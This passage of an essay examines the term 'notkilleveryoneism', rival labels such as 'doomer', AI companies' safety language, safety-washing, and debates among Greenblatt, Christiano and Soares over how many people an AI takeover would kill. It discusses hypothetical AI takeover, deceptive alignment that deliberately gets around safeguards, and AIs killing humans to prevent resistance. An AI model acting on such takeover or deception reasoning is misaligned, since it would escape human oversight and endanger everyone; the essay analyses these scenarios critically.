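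The evidence offered that people had not adopted the word was slight. The post under discussion, which objected to the label “doomer”, had not mentioned it. Still, the omission is telling, because the writer was looking for an alternative to “doomer” and Yudkowsky had just been promoting this one. Another participant thought the only hope was for somebody to launch a catchy name without waiting for agreement and see whether it spread, which Yudkowsky had more or less tried already.

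“Doomer” and similar labels did spread. The New Yorker used one in the title of Marantz's (2024) *Among the AI Doomsayers*. *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, an undated Big Technology newsletter, uses “doomer” as part of its attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in 2026 that super PACs (American political groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums) were applying the word to the whole AI safety community. David Sacks, the White House's former AI lead, blamed a “Doomer Industrial Complex” for the public's dislike of AI. After somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the company's head of global affairs was among those who blamed the rhetoric of “doomers”.

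A better name might have helped with critics like the forum commenter, who said they wanted a polite word, but it would hardly have stopped the super PACs. They could have used “AI safety,” as the Inquirer's reporter did, but they preferred an insult because they were trying to defeat the people it described.

### What companies do with “safety”

No AI company is known to have used “notkilleveryoneism” officially. This is far from proof that none has, because the most detailed study of how these companies write about safety did not look for the word.

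*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) is that study, a paper for CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction. The researchers chose OpenAI, Google and Anthropic because their chatbots have a large share of the market. They left out Microsoft, whose documents mostly addressed other businesses, and Perplexity, whose product is closer to a search engine. They searched each company's website for pages containing any of the words harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability or mitigation. They took the top 25 results for each company, screened them for relevance, and ended with 75 documents, all collected by July 2025. These were 38 announcements of new policies, committees and the like, 28 opinion pieces, and 9 pieces of guidance or research.

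De and colleagues then applied critical discourse analysis, a way of studying how a text's wording gives some people authority and makes some arrangements seem normal. They developed labels for passages, such as “Developer Responsibility” and “Cautious Innovation”. Two of them tested and revised the labels on small batches of documents before one of them labelled the whole collection. The method is good for finding recurring patterns, but it depends on the readers' judgement and does not measure how often companies say each thing.

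They found that the companies' idea of safety covered a very wide range of concerns. OpenAI assured business customers that by default it did not train its models on their data. Google warned users against trusting an AI's answers too much. Anthropic discussed models that flatter their users or express a desire for power. The companies' concerns also included bias, misinformation, bioweapons, and AI systems that act on their own against their designers' intentions. Google described deceptive alignment, in which a system recognises that its goals conflict with its instructions and deliberately gets around the safeguards. This is close to what Soares was writing about in 2023.

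The companies also accepted a share of responsibility for all this, and assigned other shares to governments, users and civil society. De and colleagues distinguish this forward-looking responsibility from accountability, the obligation to explain and answer for harm after it happens. The documents were vague about accountability. The companies wanted regulation, but Anthropic wanted it to be “as surgical as possible”, and Google advised governments to be cautious about making developers liable. The companies also often compared themselves with industries that have learned to manage danger, such as nuclear power and aviation. That comparison is open to Yudkowsky's objection that nobody would be left to learn from the failure he fears.

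Some of the breadth comes from the study's design. De and colleagues deliberately defined safety widely, including transparency and equal access, and searched for words like "trust". A page about customers' data could therefore enter the collection even if the company never called its subject "safety". This makes the study weaker evidence than it first appears that companies have stretched the word itself. It better supports the finding that companies present everyday faults and the end of humanity in one continuous account of risks they are managing.

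People who adopted “notkilleveryoneism” objected to roughly that, but De and colleagues object for the opposite reason. They are sympathetic to critics who think that talk of extinction draws attention away from discrimination, misinformation and environmental damage. Yudkowsky's complaint is that these everyday harms draw attention away from extinction. Both complaints can be true of the same documents, because a company can promise to deal with everything without saying what it will do first.

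### Why company silence proves little

Even if a thorough search showed that no company had ever used “notkilleveryoneism”, the reason would still be unclear. Companies might have found the word too blunt, or they might have had no use for it because hardly anybody outside a few forums would recognise it.

Greenwashing, the practice of making a business look kinder to the environment than it is, suggests that obscurity could easily be enough to keep companies away from the word “notkilleveryoneism”. In the standard example, hotels asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the planet, which also lowered the hotels' laundry bills. This worked because guests already cared about the planet. Meat producers put “natural” on their packaging for the same reason. In one American survey, claims about naturalness and animal welfare made more than half of consumers more inclined to buy. Companies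 borrow words that already appeal to the public, and “notkilleveryoneism” has never had that appeal.

A proper test of whether bluntness kept companies from using the word would require the word to be widely known and well liked, so that companies had a motive to adopt it and no other reason to avoid it. It has never been both. The next best test is to look at how companies treat other language that is just as plain about extinction and much better known.

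### Spread or distinctness

In the discussion about renaming the AI Alignment Forum, one commenter argued that a word for catastrophe could not become well known and still keep its meaning, at least for a while. The commenter said that anybody who wants a mainstream word that reliably refers to catastrophe must first make the idea of catastrophe mainstream. Until then, they should expect the word either to “be watered down for some time” or to stay out of the mainstream.

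A technical term spreads when people with other interests find a use for it, and they bring those interests with them. Krueger recalled that “AI safety” had won some mainstream acceptance and then lost its focus. The commenter thought that “catastrophic risk” could lose its focus too, and end up referring to accidents that kill dozens of people rather than millions or billions. “Existential risk” seemed safer, but it was also vulnerable.

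The Fair Trade movement offers some support from outside AI. A forum writer who had prepared a report on the movement wrote that after large companies became involved, existing standards weakened and weaker certification schemes multiplied. The writer also concluded that a movement can influence consumers much faster by dealing with mainstream businesses than by building an alternative supply chain. The writer considered this weak evidence about AI, and suspected that AI companies would have to take part in decisions about safety anyway.

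"Notkilleveryoneism" has stayed marginal, but its meaning has not stayed perfectly distinct, since the dictionary entry at legost.in defines it loosely enough to include harms less severe than extinction. The evidence therefore does not require a strict choice between wide use and a distinct meaning.

The plain sentence “AI might kill everyone” has become common and has kept its meaning fairly well. In the sceptical essay *Is there a ‘10%’ chance AI kills us all*, Prasad, a physician, describes the damage he expects AI might do to banks, power grids and traffic lights, then asks separately whether it could kill us all. He thinks this would be biologically hard, because a virus that spreads widely tends to evolve into milder forms. Whether or not he is right about viruses, he keeps extinction distinct from harms such as car accidents. The forum commenter's condition that the idea be familiar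 may be the important one here, because people then need less help from vocabulary to keep it apart from other ideas.

### Company heads and the risk of extinction

On 30 May 2023, a few months after the word first appeared, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating “the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority”, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and other figures signed it, including Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who ran the companies closest to building AI that might pose this risk.

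These three should have been the last people to sign if blunt talk of extinction frightened companies off, so their signatures count heavily against the general version of the claim. But the statement's wording is gentler than "notkilleveryoneism" in one respect, because "extinction" doesn't imply a culprit. The statement places AI next to pandemics and nuclear war, dangers that AI companies do not produce, and presents the response as a job for the whole world. "Notkilleveryoneism" contains the verb "kill", which raises the question of what would do the killing and who built it. A chief executive might comfortably sign the statement and still dislike the word.

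By 2026 even this difference had narrowed. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of “gambling with our lives”. Two days later, Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) reported that his post had more than 100 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, followed the post with his own estimate that AI had a greater than 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction within the next decade. Franzen recounts that, days later, Amodei published an essay calling for companies and countries to cooperate in pacing the development of the most advanced AI, and for more outside observers.

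These warnings do not all have the same standing. Coxon was attacking his former employers, so his post doesn't show what a company is willing to say. Hubinger gave a personal estimate on a social network, not one published in a company's name. Amodei does speak for Anthropic, and his proposals were about the pace of development and outside scrutiny. But a company that wanted above all to keep the words “AI” and “extinction” apart would not have had a senior researcher publicly giving a numerical estimate of the risk. The official documents that De and colleagues collected had also mentioned existential threats by the summer of 2025.

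So blunt language does not reliably deter companies from discussing human extinction by AI. They may still avoid the word "notkilleveryoneism", whose joke and awkward grammar make it a poor fit for a corporate announcement. That would protect the word from corporate use but do little for the cause, because a company can present itself as the responsible one on extinction without using the word.

### Sincerity and “existential safety washing”

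When the head of a company warns that its product might end the human race, the simplest explanation is that he believes it. Coxon maintained that people building the most advanced AI sincerely thought it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had worked among them at both companies and had no evident reason to flatter them.

The philosopher LaBossiere offers a commercial explanation. Frightening warnings can persuade a government to build what he calls regulatory walls, which established, well-funded companies can get past but new competitors cannot. Prasad adds that the warnings advertise the technology, because people who believe it is powerful enough to wipe out humanity will more easily believe it can give medical advice or plan a holiday.

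Neither explanation requires the speaker to be insincere, and Prasad thinks the people issuing the warnings mean them. Big Technology's writer also allows that "doomers" may have reached their conclusions in good faith while other people exploited them for different ends. Someone can believe a warning and profit from it, so arguments about whether Altman or Amodei is sincere settle less than both sides tend to suppose.

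A more useful accusation is safety-washing, which means presenting a company or product as safer than its conduct justifies. One forum post lists several ways to do it. A company can choose whichever approach to safety is most convenient. It can say “safety” when it means that its chatbot is unbiased and inoffensive. It can also set up a safety team, show it off to journalists and give it little power. A word like “notkilleveryoneism” could help against the misleading use of “safety” by making the change of meaning obvious, but it wouldn't give a safety team more power.

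A commenter on that post thought the big companies had already moved on to something worse, “existential safety washing”. The commenter said that Google DeepMind and OpenAI employed people to work specifically on extinction, and that this had placated the communities that should have been most alarmed. The commenter wanted those communities to push for a moratorium on AGI instead. If this is right, a more exact name for the problem does not prevent this, since the companies had adopted that exact problem and, in the commenter's view, carried on much as before.

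Outsiders can check a company's climate claims against its emissions, but they have no comparable measure for extinction risk. Another commenter under the same post warned that “safety-washing” could become a bludgeon against anyone who prefers a different approach. The commenter described a researcher who considers extinction far-fetched and works on preventing deaths from faulty medical systems. This person is making AI safer by any ordinary standard, and accusing them of fraud for saying so would be unjust. The commenter liked “existential safety” as a name for the narrower work, which would serve most of the purpose of “notkilleveryoneism” without the joke.

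Even without a measure, companies' conduct offers some clues. De and colleagues found companies naming existential threats while leaving it unclear who would answer for any harm, which is consistent with the accusation but also with honest people not having worked out the answer. OpenAI's behaviour is harder to excuse. Altman signed the 2023 statement, yet by 2026, according to the Inquirer, his company was among the backers of super PACs that derided the AI safety community as “doomers” who stood in the way of American progress. A company can reasonably agree that a danger exists and still oppose a particular law against it, but that is different from backing groups that ridicule people for a fear its own chief executive has endorsed.

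Anthropic faces nearly the opposite suspicion. The same super PACs accused the safety community of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic, which received early investment from some of the movement's largest donors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised that company's safety practices, denied that campaigners were raising the alarm to help AI companies. But he saw a real risk that many campaigners were “too cozy” with AI companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt the companies much.

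Campaigners have a practical reason for this reluctance. The participant who was puzzled by the survey pointed out that the public looked to climatologists on global warming and to doctors on cigarettes. On AI, the credible experts include leading AI scientists and even the heads of AI companies, many of whom signed the 2023 statement. Anyone who dismisses those signatures as washing gives up some of the best evidence that the danger deserves attention. “Very unfortunately,” the participant concluded, “we may depend on our good relations with them.”

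## Whether “kill everyone” describes the danger accurately

After Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Goedecke wrote in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that many AI researchers seriously believe AI could kill everyone. Many people hear such talk as a figure of speech. Some who take the danger as seriously as these researchers do expect that an AI that seized control of the world would probably leave at least a few humans alive, and one of them considers “notkilleveryoneism” misleading for that reason.

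### “Any survivors”

Yudkowsky set the lowest bar for success, counting alignment as solved “if there are any survivors”. A single survivor would be enough. If he is right that existing techniques could not achieve even that, most of the work is getting a powerful AI to respect any limit at all, and whoever managed that could probably go on to save far more than one person. Yudkowsky was describing where he thinks the difficulty lies, and did not mean that a world with one survivor would be acceptable.

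"Kill everyone" leaves out a great deal of the danger. Christiano uses the word more narrowly still, for the risk that your own AI deliberately kills everyone. The invented cases below show how much these ideas differ.

| Outcome | Is everybody dead? | Does Christiano's sense of the word cover it? | Is it an existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI releases a virus that kills every human | Yes | Yes | Yes |
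| An AI's factories overheat the Earth and nobody survives | Yes | Probably, if the AI foresaw the deaths | Yes |
| An AI takes over and two billion people die | No | No | Yes, if humanity permanently loses most of its prospects |
| An AI takes over and looks after everybody | No | No | Yes, on the same condition |
| Terrorists use an AI to design a plague that kills everybody | Yes | No | Yes |

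Christiano's word “deliberately” doesn't fit the overheated Earth well, because it usually suggests that the killer wanted the deaths. In the story that Yudkowsky and Soares tell most often, people die as a side effect of the AI taking energy and materials. Christiano presumably meant to include that story, but he didn't say so.

### The case for expecting survivors

Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher who sometimes calls himself a “doomer”, defended the word in a forum post, *Response to nostalgebraist*. A commenter, probably Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that if AI took over, the chance that literally all humans would die was below 50 per cent, though there was a substantial chance that at least a billion would. The commenter argued that an AI might spare people because it was very slightly kind, much as humans probably wouldn't exterminate every alien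 species they met, or because somebody else would reward it for keeping them alive. Greenblatt later argued the same case at length under his own name.

Soares makes the opposing argument in his post *But why would the AI kill us?*, starting from an AI that is completely indifferent to humans. Such an AI would burn plants and animals for fuel, since they hold more energy than it would take to collect them. It might also enclose the Sun to capture its light, which would freeze the Earth. The AI would also have a reason to get rid of people, because they had just built one superintelligence and might build another. Soares answers the objection that humans have not killed all the cows by saying that humans don't yet know how to turn a cow's matter into something more useful to them than a cow, and that the number of horses fell sharply once there were cars.

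Christiano replied under the post that if AI took over, billions of deaths were closer to 50 per cent likely than 99 per cent. He wanted Soares to estimate how much the AI would gain by killing humans, and guessed that it would get between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Sparing them would mainly delay the AI, perhaps by a month, while it took care not to make the planet uninhabitable. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about 100 dollars a year, and people willingly spend much more than that on preserving the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in. Because the AI would gain so little, even a faint preference for or against human survival would decide the matter.

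Christiano hardly disputes Soares's argument that an indifferent AI would kill everyone, but he doubts that the AI would be perfectly indifferent. Soares accepted that his post had not argued that it would be, and referred readers elsewhere for his view that making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

Christiano did not think the danger was small. He thought war between AI systems was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. A few days' head start might decide a war, even though it would matter little to a civilisation with the whole universe ahead of it, so an AI at war might seize whatever humans need to live. He also feared that a fairly weak AI would kill people to stop them from resisting, or that an AI would have a goal incompatible with human life, such as turning the Earth into a giant datacentre.

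### Greenblatt's numbers

Greenblatt turned these considerations into an estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published in 2025 during the arguments over Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He guessed that an AI takeover would have about a 25 per cent chance of causing human extinction and would, on average, kill about half of the people alive. He defined takeover as AIs seizing effectively all power while acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions, and extinction as the takeover leaving every human dead within 300 years.

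Greenblatt first considered industrial growth. If the AIs expanded their factories and power stations as fast as they could, the waste heat might boil the oceans and kill everyone as a side effect. Keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources that the AIs could eventually reach. Greenblatt thought it 85 per cent likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to do this. He gave a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough, for instance because the AIs were impatient or were racing each other and could not agree to slow down. That left roughly a 70 per cent chance that a small motive would exist and be enough. After allowing for AIs with stronger motives to keep people alive and for AIs with no wish to expand quickly, he put the chance of extinction through industrial growth at 15 per cent.

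He added about 4 per cent for AIs that actively wanted to kill people or do something to them that amounts to killing. If industrial growth did not cause extinction, he guessed that the struggle for power during the takeover would kill a quarter of all people on average, with a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. Together, these estimates give roughly a 25 per cent chance of extinction. In the other 75 per cent of cases, about 35 per cent of people would die on average, so his overall estimate was that half of humanity would die.

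Greenblatt called *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* “pretty low-effort notes” on a very speculative topic. Its figures are guesses multiplied by other guesses, and one commenter on the LessWrong copy doubted that anyone knew enough to give a number at all. Greenblatt became somewhat more pessimistic in that discussion. He raised his estimate of the chance that rapid industrial growth would kill most people to perhaps 35 per cent, and said that much of the change in his views came from uncertainty about what should count as extinction.

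The estimates nonetheless explain the complaint about the word. If they are even roughly right, “kill everyone” describes about a quarter of takeovers, and in a typical takeover enormous numbers of people die but some survive.

### How far a little kindness goes

Several people in that discussion thought Greenblatt had misunderstood what an AI would do if it cared slightly about humans. One compared the AI to a shopper who values a peach at five dollars and an apple at five cents. The shopper likes apples, but will buy peaches every time rather than spend one per cent of the fruit budget on apples. In the same way, an AI might prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical universe without them, and still kill the humans if this gained it one more galaxy. Even a billionth of the reachable universe may be an entire galaxy with a hundred billion stars.

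Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, in which the AI gives up a small share of its resources, however much it could otherwise do with them. He said that even people who try to do the most good overall would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. One critic denied that humans respect the wishes of weaker beings in any way that would keep them safe. Others doubted that a machine that acquired its goals differently from humans would share this human trait, and one called the comparison a generalisation from a single example.

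I find neither position secure, because both rest on analogies with minds that are not superintelligences, and nobody has one to examine.

A stranger argument is that an AI might keep humans alive for trade, since it could one day meet aliens who would give it something in return. Greenblatt also included “acausal” trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return. Christiano gave the example of humans who survive elsewhere and run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have won, then reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that could not rule out being in such a simulation would have a reason to spare people. One critic replied that a buyer interested in humans may not want what humans want, since some aliens might prefer a pristine copy in storage and others a pleasant zoo.

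Another commenter thought the takeover itself was by far the most likely route to extinction. They argued that an AI only a little smarter than humanity would face threats from missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and that a killer virus would remove them all at once. Greenblatt pointed out that coups are often surprisingly bloodless. But his critics noted that coup leaders usually want a population to govern, and an AI may not need one.

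Other estimates are much higher than Greenblatt's. One forum writer's figures implied that an AI takeover would kill about 89 per cent of people on average. This writer doubted that a misaligned AI would calmly weigh what it would take to keep humans alive against the value of distant galaxies. A discovery in physics, for instance, might overturn its picture of the world and lead it to kill people even at great risk to itself.

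### What counts as killing

If an AI scanned everybody's brain, destroyed the bodies and kept the scans, Greenblatt would count this as death, except for people who had agreed to it or would be content with it on reflection. He also counted as death some changes that leave the body alive, such as rewiring people's brains so that they approve of the AI. His main critic on this point thought that an AI with slight kindness toward humans would be much more likely to store or simulate them than to let them live on as before, since it could trade the copies with a wider range of buyers. Greenblatt observed that their disagreement about fatalities seemed to depend on whether such copying counted as death.

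Soares defined death in a similar way. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he expected it to build an improved imitation of them, which he did not count as sparing anybody. The gap between a confident "everyone dies" and Greenblatt's 25 per cent therefore comes partly from different definitions of death and partly from different expectations about what the AI would do.

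### How Yudkowsky and Soares have answered

The commenter under Byrnes's post suspected Yudkowsky and Soares of being somewhat disingenuous. The commenter said they often spoke of literally everybody dying but admitted, when pressed, that an AI might plausibly spare some people. The commenter quoted Yudkowsky's answer that he sometimes mentions the possibility of an AI storing people and selling them to aliens a billion years later. Yudkowsky thought this covered the real uncertainty without drawing the public into questions he did not expect it to think about sensibly. Soares was somewhat persuaded that leaving the possibility out altogether could mislead people.

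A participant in the discussion of Soares's own post made the same accusation more carefully, arguing that most people care far more about whether somebody will kill them and their families than about who controls distant galaxies. If death is not nearly certain, saying that it is could frighten those people into supporting a cause they would otherwise care less about. By the same reasoning, climate campaigners should not claim that missing the next emissions target will soon kill every human. Soares rejected the charge. He agreed that it would be wrong to say "humanity will die" when he meant that humanity would live on in a corner of the solar system, but he thought that outcome unlikely. He compared alien zoos and revived brain scans to an afterlife, noting that people who believe in heaven still warn their friends about lethal dangers without adding that death may not be the end.

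Yudkowsky and Soares give their fullest answer since *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on the book's website, under the heading *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*. They say it is overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone, probably by consuming the Earth for resources, but that the book's title does not express complete certainty. They compare it to shouting “You'll die!” at a friend about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend's life and leave them paralysed. But the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's podcast episode about Soares, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, called the book “unequivocal” and said that listeners could probably tell as much from the title.

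The comparison with poison is a good defence against the complaint that the title lacks a “probably”. It is less useful against Greenblatt because it depends on the poison being nearly always fatal. If a poison killed one drinker in four and left most of the others injured or captive, “You'll die!” would still be a reasonable warning to shout across a room, but it would be a poor label for the bottle. The name “notkilleveryoneism” is closer to a label than to a shouted warning.

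### A name and a probability

Byrnes tried to separate the name of a problem from a claim about how likely it is. Someone may say that they work on notkilleveryoneism and also that an AI takeover, or some other permanent loss of human control, is more than 90 per cent likely. It would be a mistake to combine the two and tell people that AI is more than 90 per cent likely to kill everyone. Byrnes did not think he had made this mistake, and he promised to be careful not to. He considered 90 per cent too high in any case.

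The commenter was not satisfied, and thought the name was misleading when used by people who did not regard literal extinction as the central result of an AI takeover. The commenter accepted that people could say AI would kill literally everyone if they had considered the counterarguments and still believed it.

The Putin comparison imagines someone who claims to work on “Putin not-kill-everybody-in-US-ism”. When a listener asks whether they really expect Vladimir Putin to kill every person in the United States, they say no, although it might be possible if he took over the world. They actually work to keep him from gaining more power, because he might start a war that kills more than ten million people and because bad rulers do harm for a long time. The listener would feel misled, because the name describes an outcome the speaker does not expect.

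Byrnes still has a point, because names often refer to unlikely outcomes. People who buy fire insurance aren't claiming that their house will burn down. But they already know that house fires are rare, so they don't need to learn that from the name. Most people don't know what usually happens in an AI takeover, and they may reasonably take the name as information about it. The Putin comparison exaggerates in the other direction. Hardly anyone would put the chance of his killing every American at one in four, even if he gained far more power, whereas that is Greenblatt's own estimate for extinction after a takeover. The commenter didn't claim that the two dangers were alike in structure.

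Byrnes conceded part of the argument. He said that he did not use “notkilleveryoneism” himself, though he sometimes wrote of “extinction risk”, and he agreed that he should consider whether he thought extinction was much less likely than AI takeover.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover, and a 40 per cent chance that a takeover would kill everyone. The chance of extinction by this route is then 8 per cent, and the chance of a takeover with survivors is 12 per cent. Saying “there is a 20 per cent chance that AI kills everyone” would overstate the risk of extinction by a factor of two and a half, while giving only the 8 per cent figure would leave out most of the risk of takeover.

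Suppose researchers can either halve the chance of an AI takeover or make AIs slightly kinder, which would halve the chance that a takeover kills everyone without making a takeover less likely.

| | Takeover | Extinction | Takeover with survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Takeover half as likely | 10% | 4% | 6% |
| Takeover half as likely to kill everyone | 20% | 4% | 16% |

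Preventing AI takeovers and making AIs slightly kinder are equally good projects if judged by extinction alone. But slightly kinder AIs would take over just as often, and more of those takeovers would leave humans alive under machine rule. Someone who took “notkilleveryoneism” literally would have no reason to prefer either project, although most people who use the word would surely rather prevent the takeover.

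In practice few researchers face that choice, because most are trying to prevent takeovers. This is why Greenblatt thought that disagreements about fatalities should not change anyone's actions much, even if one person put the chance of extinction after a takeover at 10 per cent and another at 90. Christiano likewise found the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it was 10, 50 or 90 per cent.

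The distinction between extinction and takeover matters more when people compare their estimates. One forum writer understood Joshua Achiam of OpenAI to put the chance that misaligned AI would kill all humans by 2032 at around one in a million, and wanted to know why. Achiam might have thought that sufficiently capable AI would not exist by then, that misalignment would never lead to a takeover, or that a takeover would leave survivors. In the last case, he and the writer might have disagreed about little except whether a takeover would kill everyone. Another writer, who called himself a rosy optimist, estimated the risk of extinction from misalignment at 2.6 per cent. He then described this as roughly one chance in fifty that AI would kill you and everyone you love, “or leave the world no longer in humanity's hands”. The quoted phrase describes a takeover, which should have a higher probability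 than extinction.

“Doom” is also ambiguous. Arc Magazine reports that Yudkowsky puts the odds of doom at 99.5 per cent and Soares puts them above 95 per cent, but a reader cannot tell how much of that probability is for extinction.

### Ordinary fear and the far future

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, made a different objection in an essay about how people should feel if AIs rule a distant future without humans. In the passages that Byrnes quotes, the blogger complains that people who call their position notkilleveryoneism don't use "these regular-Joe words" the way a regular Joe would. Nostalgebraist argues that everybody is going to die even without AI, probably within a hundred years, and that an ordinary person who hears the word thinks of their own death and their family's. According to nostalgebraist, the people who use it are really worried about what happens to the universe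 afterwards. That is a concern of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now.

Byrnes replied that "doomers" have both worries. They fear that an AI that wiped out humanity would go on to create a future they don't want. They also don't want to be murdered, and some have children with plans of their own. If the word is part of an effort to persuade the public, it appeals to the wish not to be murdered. Byrnes saw nothing wrong with starting there, since that reason is easier to grasp.

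That is a sound defence of anyone who really has both motives. Nostalgebraist's remark about old age is also weaker than it looks. Whatever one's theory about distant galaxies, a thirty-year-old who dies in an AI takeover loses perhaps fifty years of life, and if everybody dies at once, nobody is left to carry on what they cared about.

Other critics have also suspected a hidden motive. *They might turn me into a Luddite at this rate*, published on Freethought Blogs in June 2023, included the charge that the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction concealed a secret, because the main impetus for such statements came from the “TESCREAL” worldview. The acronym covers a family of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. The same passage said that not everyone who signed the statement belonged to these movements. This limits the charge, since a signatory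 who had never thought about the far future could still want to avoid extinction.

The objection has more force against Soares, who said he had not thought in great depth about whether humans would end up dead, in a zoo or on a spare asteroid, because this mattered little to him beside the chance to make the future of the universe wonderful. He also doubted that most people, on reflection, care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and their families. Arc Magazine notes that he and Yudkowsky think a safe superintelligence would eventually be desirable, so their aim is larger than keeping people alive. None of this makes them insincere when they say they expect AI to kill everyone, but their concern does not depend on whether it would, while for many of their listeners that question would settle the matter.

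The difference between the two motives is clearest when an AI takes over and treats people well. Byrnes's Average Joe, who wanted only not to be murdered, might be relieved. Someone who cares about the long-term future might consider the takeover nearly as bad as extinction, because humans would have lost the power to decide what happens next. The commenter under Byrnes's post pointed out that some people do expect AIs to take full control while humans live on in good conditions. A campaign against killing everyone gives those people no reason to object to that outcome, so anyone who wants to persuade them has to argue about control.

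## Whether the joke made the concern seem unserious

A funny name may make it harder to get a hearing for arguments about extinction or control. Some people who dislike the word's tone find it frivolous, while others find it cliquish because it sounds like slang that outsiders have to learn. It is also alarming, since it brings everyone's death into a conversation about software.

The complaint that the word is alarming is hard to reconcile with the complaint that it is a joke, because a listener who laughs the word off has not been frightened by it. Black humour can be funny and upsetting at once, but no replacement is likely to satisfy both critics, since a sober synonym would still be alarming and a gentler joke would still seem unserious.

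### Few named critics

No official, journalist or academic appears to have said publicly that the word is childish, or that they could not use it at work. The closest to a named critic is Ben Landau-Taylor, who wrote in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Palladium Magazine, 31 January 2025) that Yudkowsky coined the word to establish a name that nobody could co-opt, and that it “unsurprisingly” failed to catch on among the people it was meant to describe. His account of who coined the word and why is more definite than anything from the word's first months, but he was writing two years later and as a critic of the movement.

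His only criticism of the word is “unsurprisingly.” He may have thought it too silly, or just too long. The forum commenter who called the word unsuitable gave no reason either.

The small number of complaints about the word is only weak evidence in its favour, because officials who have never come across it cannot object to it, and people who enjoy using it among friends can say “extinction risk” to politicians.

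### Silly names that succeeded

*Anti FOOM stop trying to make your cute pet name the thing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more general complaint about humorous names. "FOOM" is the community's nickname for an AI improving itself so fast that nobody has time to react. The title's objection to a group pushing its "cute pet name" on everybody else applies at least as well to "notkilleveryoneism".

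One commenter replied with a list of silly names that people had taken seriously. “Brexit”, as the commenter remembered it, began as a joking variation on “Grexit”, the word for a Greek departure from the euro. “YIMBY” (“yes in my back yard”) is a silly name based on another silly name, and the pro-housing campaigners who use it have built a coalition and changed policy. The list also included #MeToo, the “Don't Say Gay” bill, “woke”, and “RINO” (“Republican in name only”), an insult for moderate Republicans.

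These examples show that a cause can succeed despite a silly name, but not that silliness helps, because the commenter chose successes and few people remember the silly names that failed. Several of them are names that people gave to something they opposed. Opponents of a Florida bill called it “Don't Say Gay”, and the commenter said “woke” had helped the people who campaigned against it. In the argument over AI, “doomer” best fits this pattern. The names that campaigners chose for themselves, such as YIMBY, are short and easy to say, unlike “notkilleveryoneism”.

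The word's defenders can still point out that jokes spread. A meme account has the word in its name, although its followers may have come for the pictures. An odd word may also make people ask what it means, but a stranger who hears “notkilleveryoneism” has to ask that before asking about the danger. When Ladish instead tells strangers plainly that “we might all die,” they ask about the danger directly. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that they swear and ask him to tell them more.

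Soares's case for speaking plainly suggests a more specific problem with the joke. He has argued that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so raising the danger as if ashamed of it encourages them to find it shameful, while treating it as an obvious and serious threat makes it easier for them to do the same. A joke can be a sign of that shame, because it lets the speaker back down if the listener scoffs. Among people who already share the worry, the speaker has no need to back down, and the joke may just be relief from a grim subject. Soares used the word in a technical post, for readers who mostly knew his views.

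The idea can sound silly whatever it is called. Hank Green, a popular science presenter who made a paid video with ControlAI, told the Inquirer that he took a range of views seriously but leaned toward thinking “it's silly to think AI would kill us”. Sober names have also attracted scorn. Krueger writes in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that the Trump administration and technology interests associated “AI safety” with “wokeness” and used that to dismiss worries about both unemployment and extinction. Some people in the field responded by renaming their work “AI security”.

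### The language of a small group

Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, compared a sceptic's visit to a conference on the dangers of AGI to attending a service of somebody else's faith. He met many friendly people and often encountered an “unshakable belief in imagined threats”. Salvaggio was describing a community rather than the word “notkilleveryoneism”, but private vocabulary can strengthen the impression of a faith, because members recognise one another by it and newcomers notice that they don't understand it.

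Insiders have complained about this too. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a survey, from about two years earlier, that asked 17 prominent AI safety experts about the community's biggest mistakes. Their main complaints were “overly theoretical argumentation” and “being too insular”. A survey of 17 insiders doesn't show how the public sees the movement. John Sherman, a former television producer who now campaigns on extinction risk, wanted ordinary people to raise the subject in their own communities, instead of “strangers from a foreign land speaking a different language”.

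The community has argued at more length about another of its half-jokes, "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause catastrophe. *Stop talking about p(doom)* urged everyone trying to reduce existential risk to drop the term, because nobody could tell which probability it meant. It might be the chance that AI kills us within ten years, or within two hundred, or the chance that it kills us if somebody builds a superintelligence. The post described its argument as complete speculation, partly informed by quarrels on Twitter.

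*In partial defence of p(doom)* conceded that the term "p(doom)" was not particularly worth spreading, because people who can easily see what those around them believe may become reluctant to hold or share a different view. But the author thought it gave people who already know it a slightly quicker way to find out where everyone stands and why they disagree. The same applies to "notkilleveryoneism". It saves time between people who have read the same forums, but there is little reason to teach it to anyone else.

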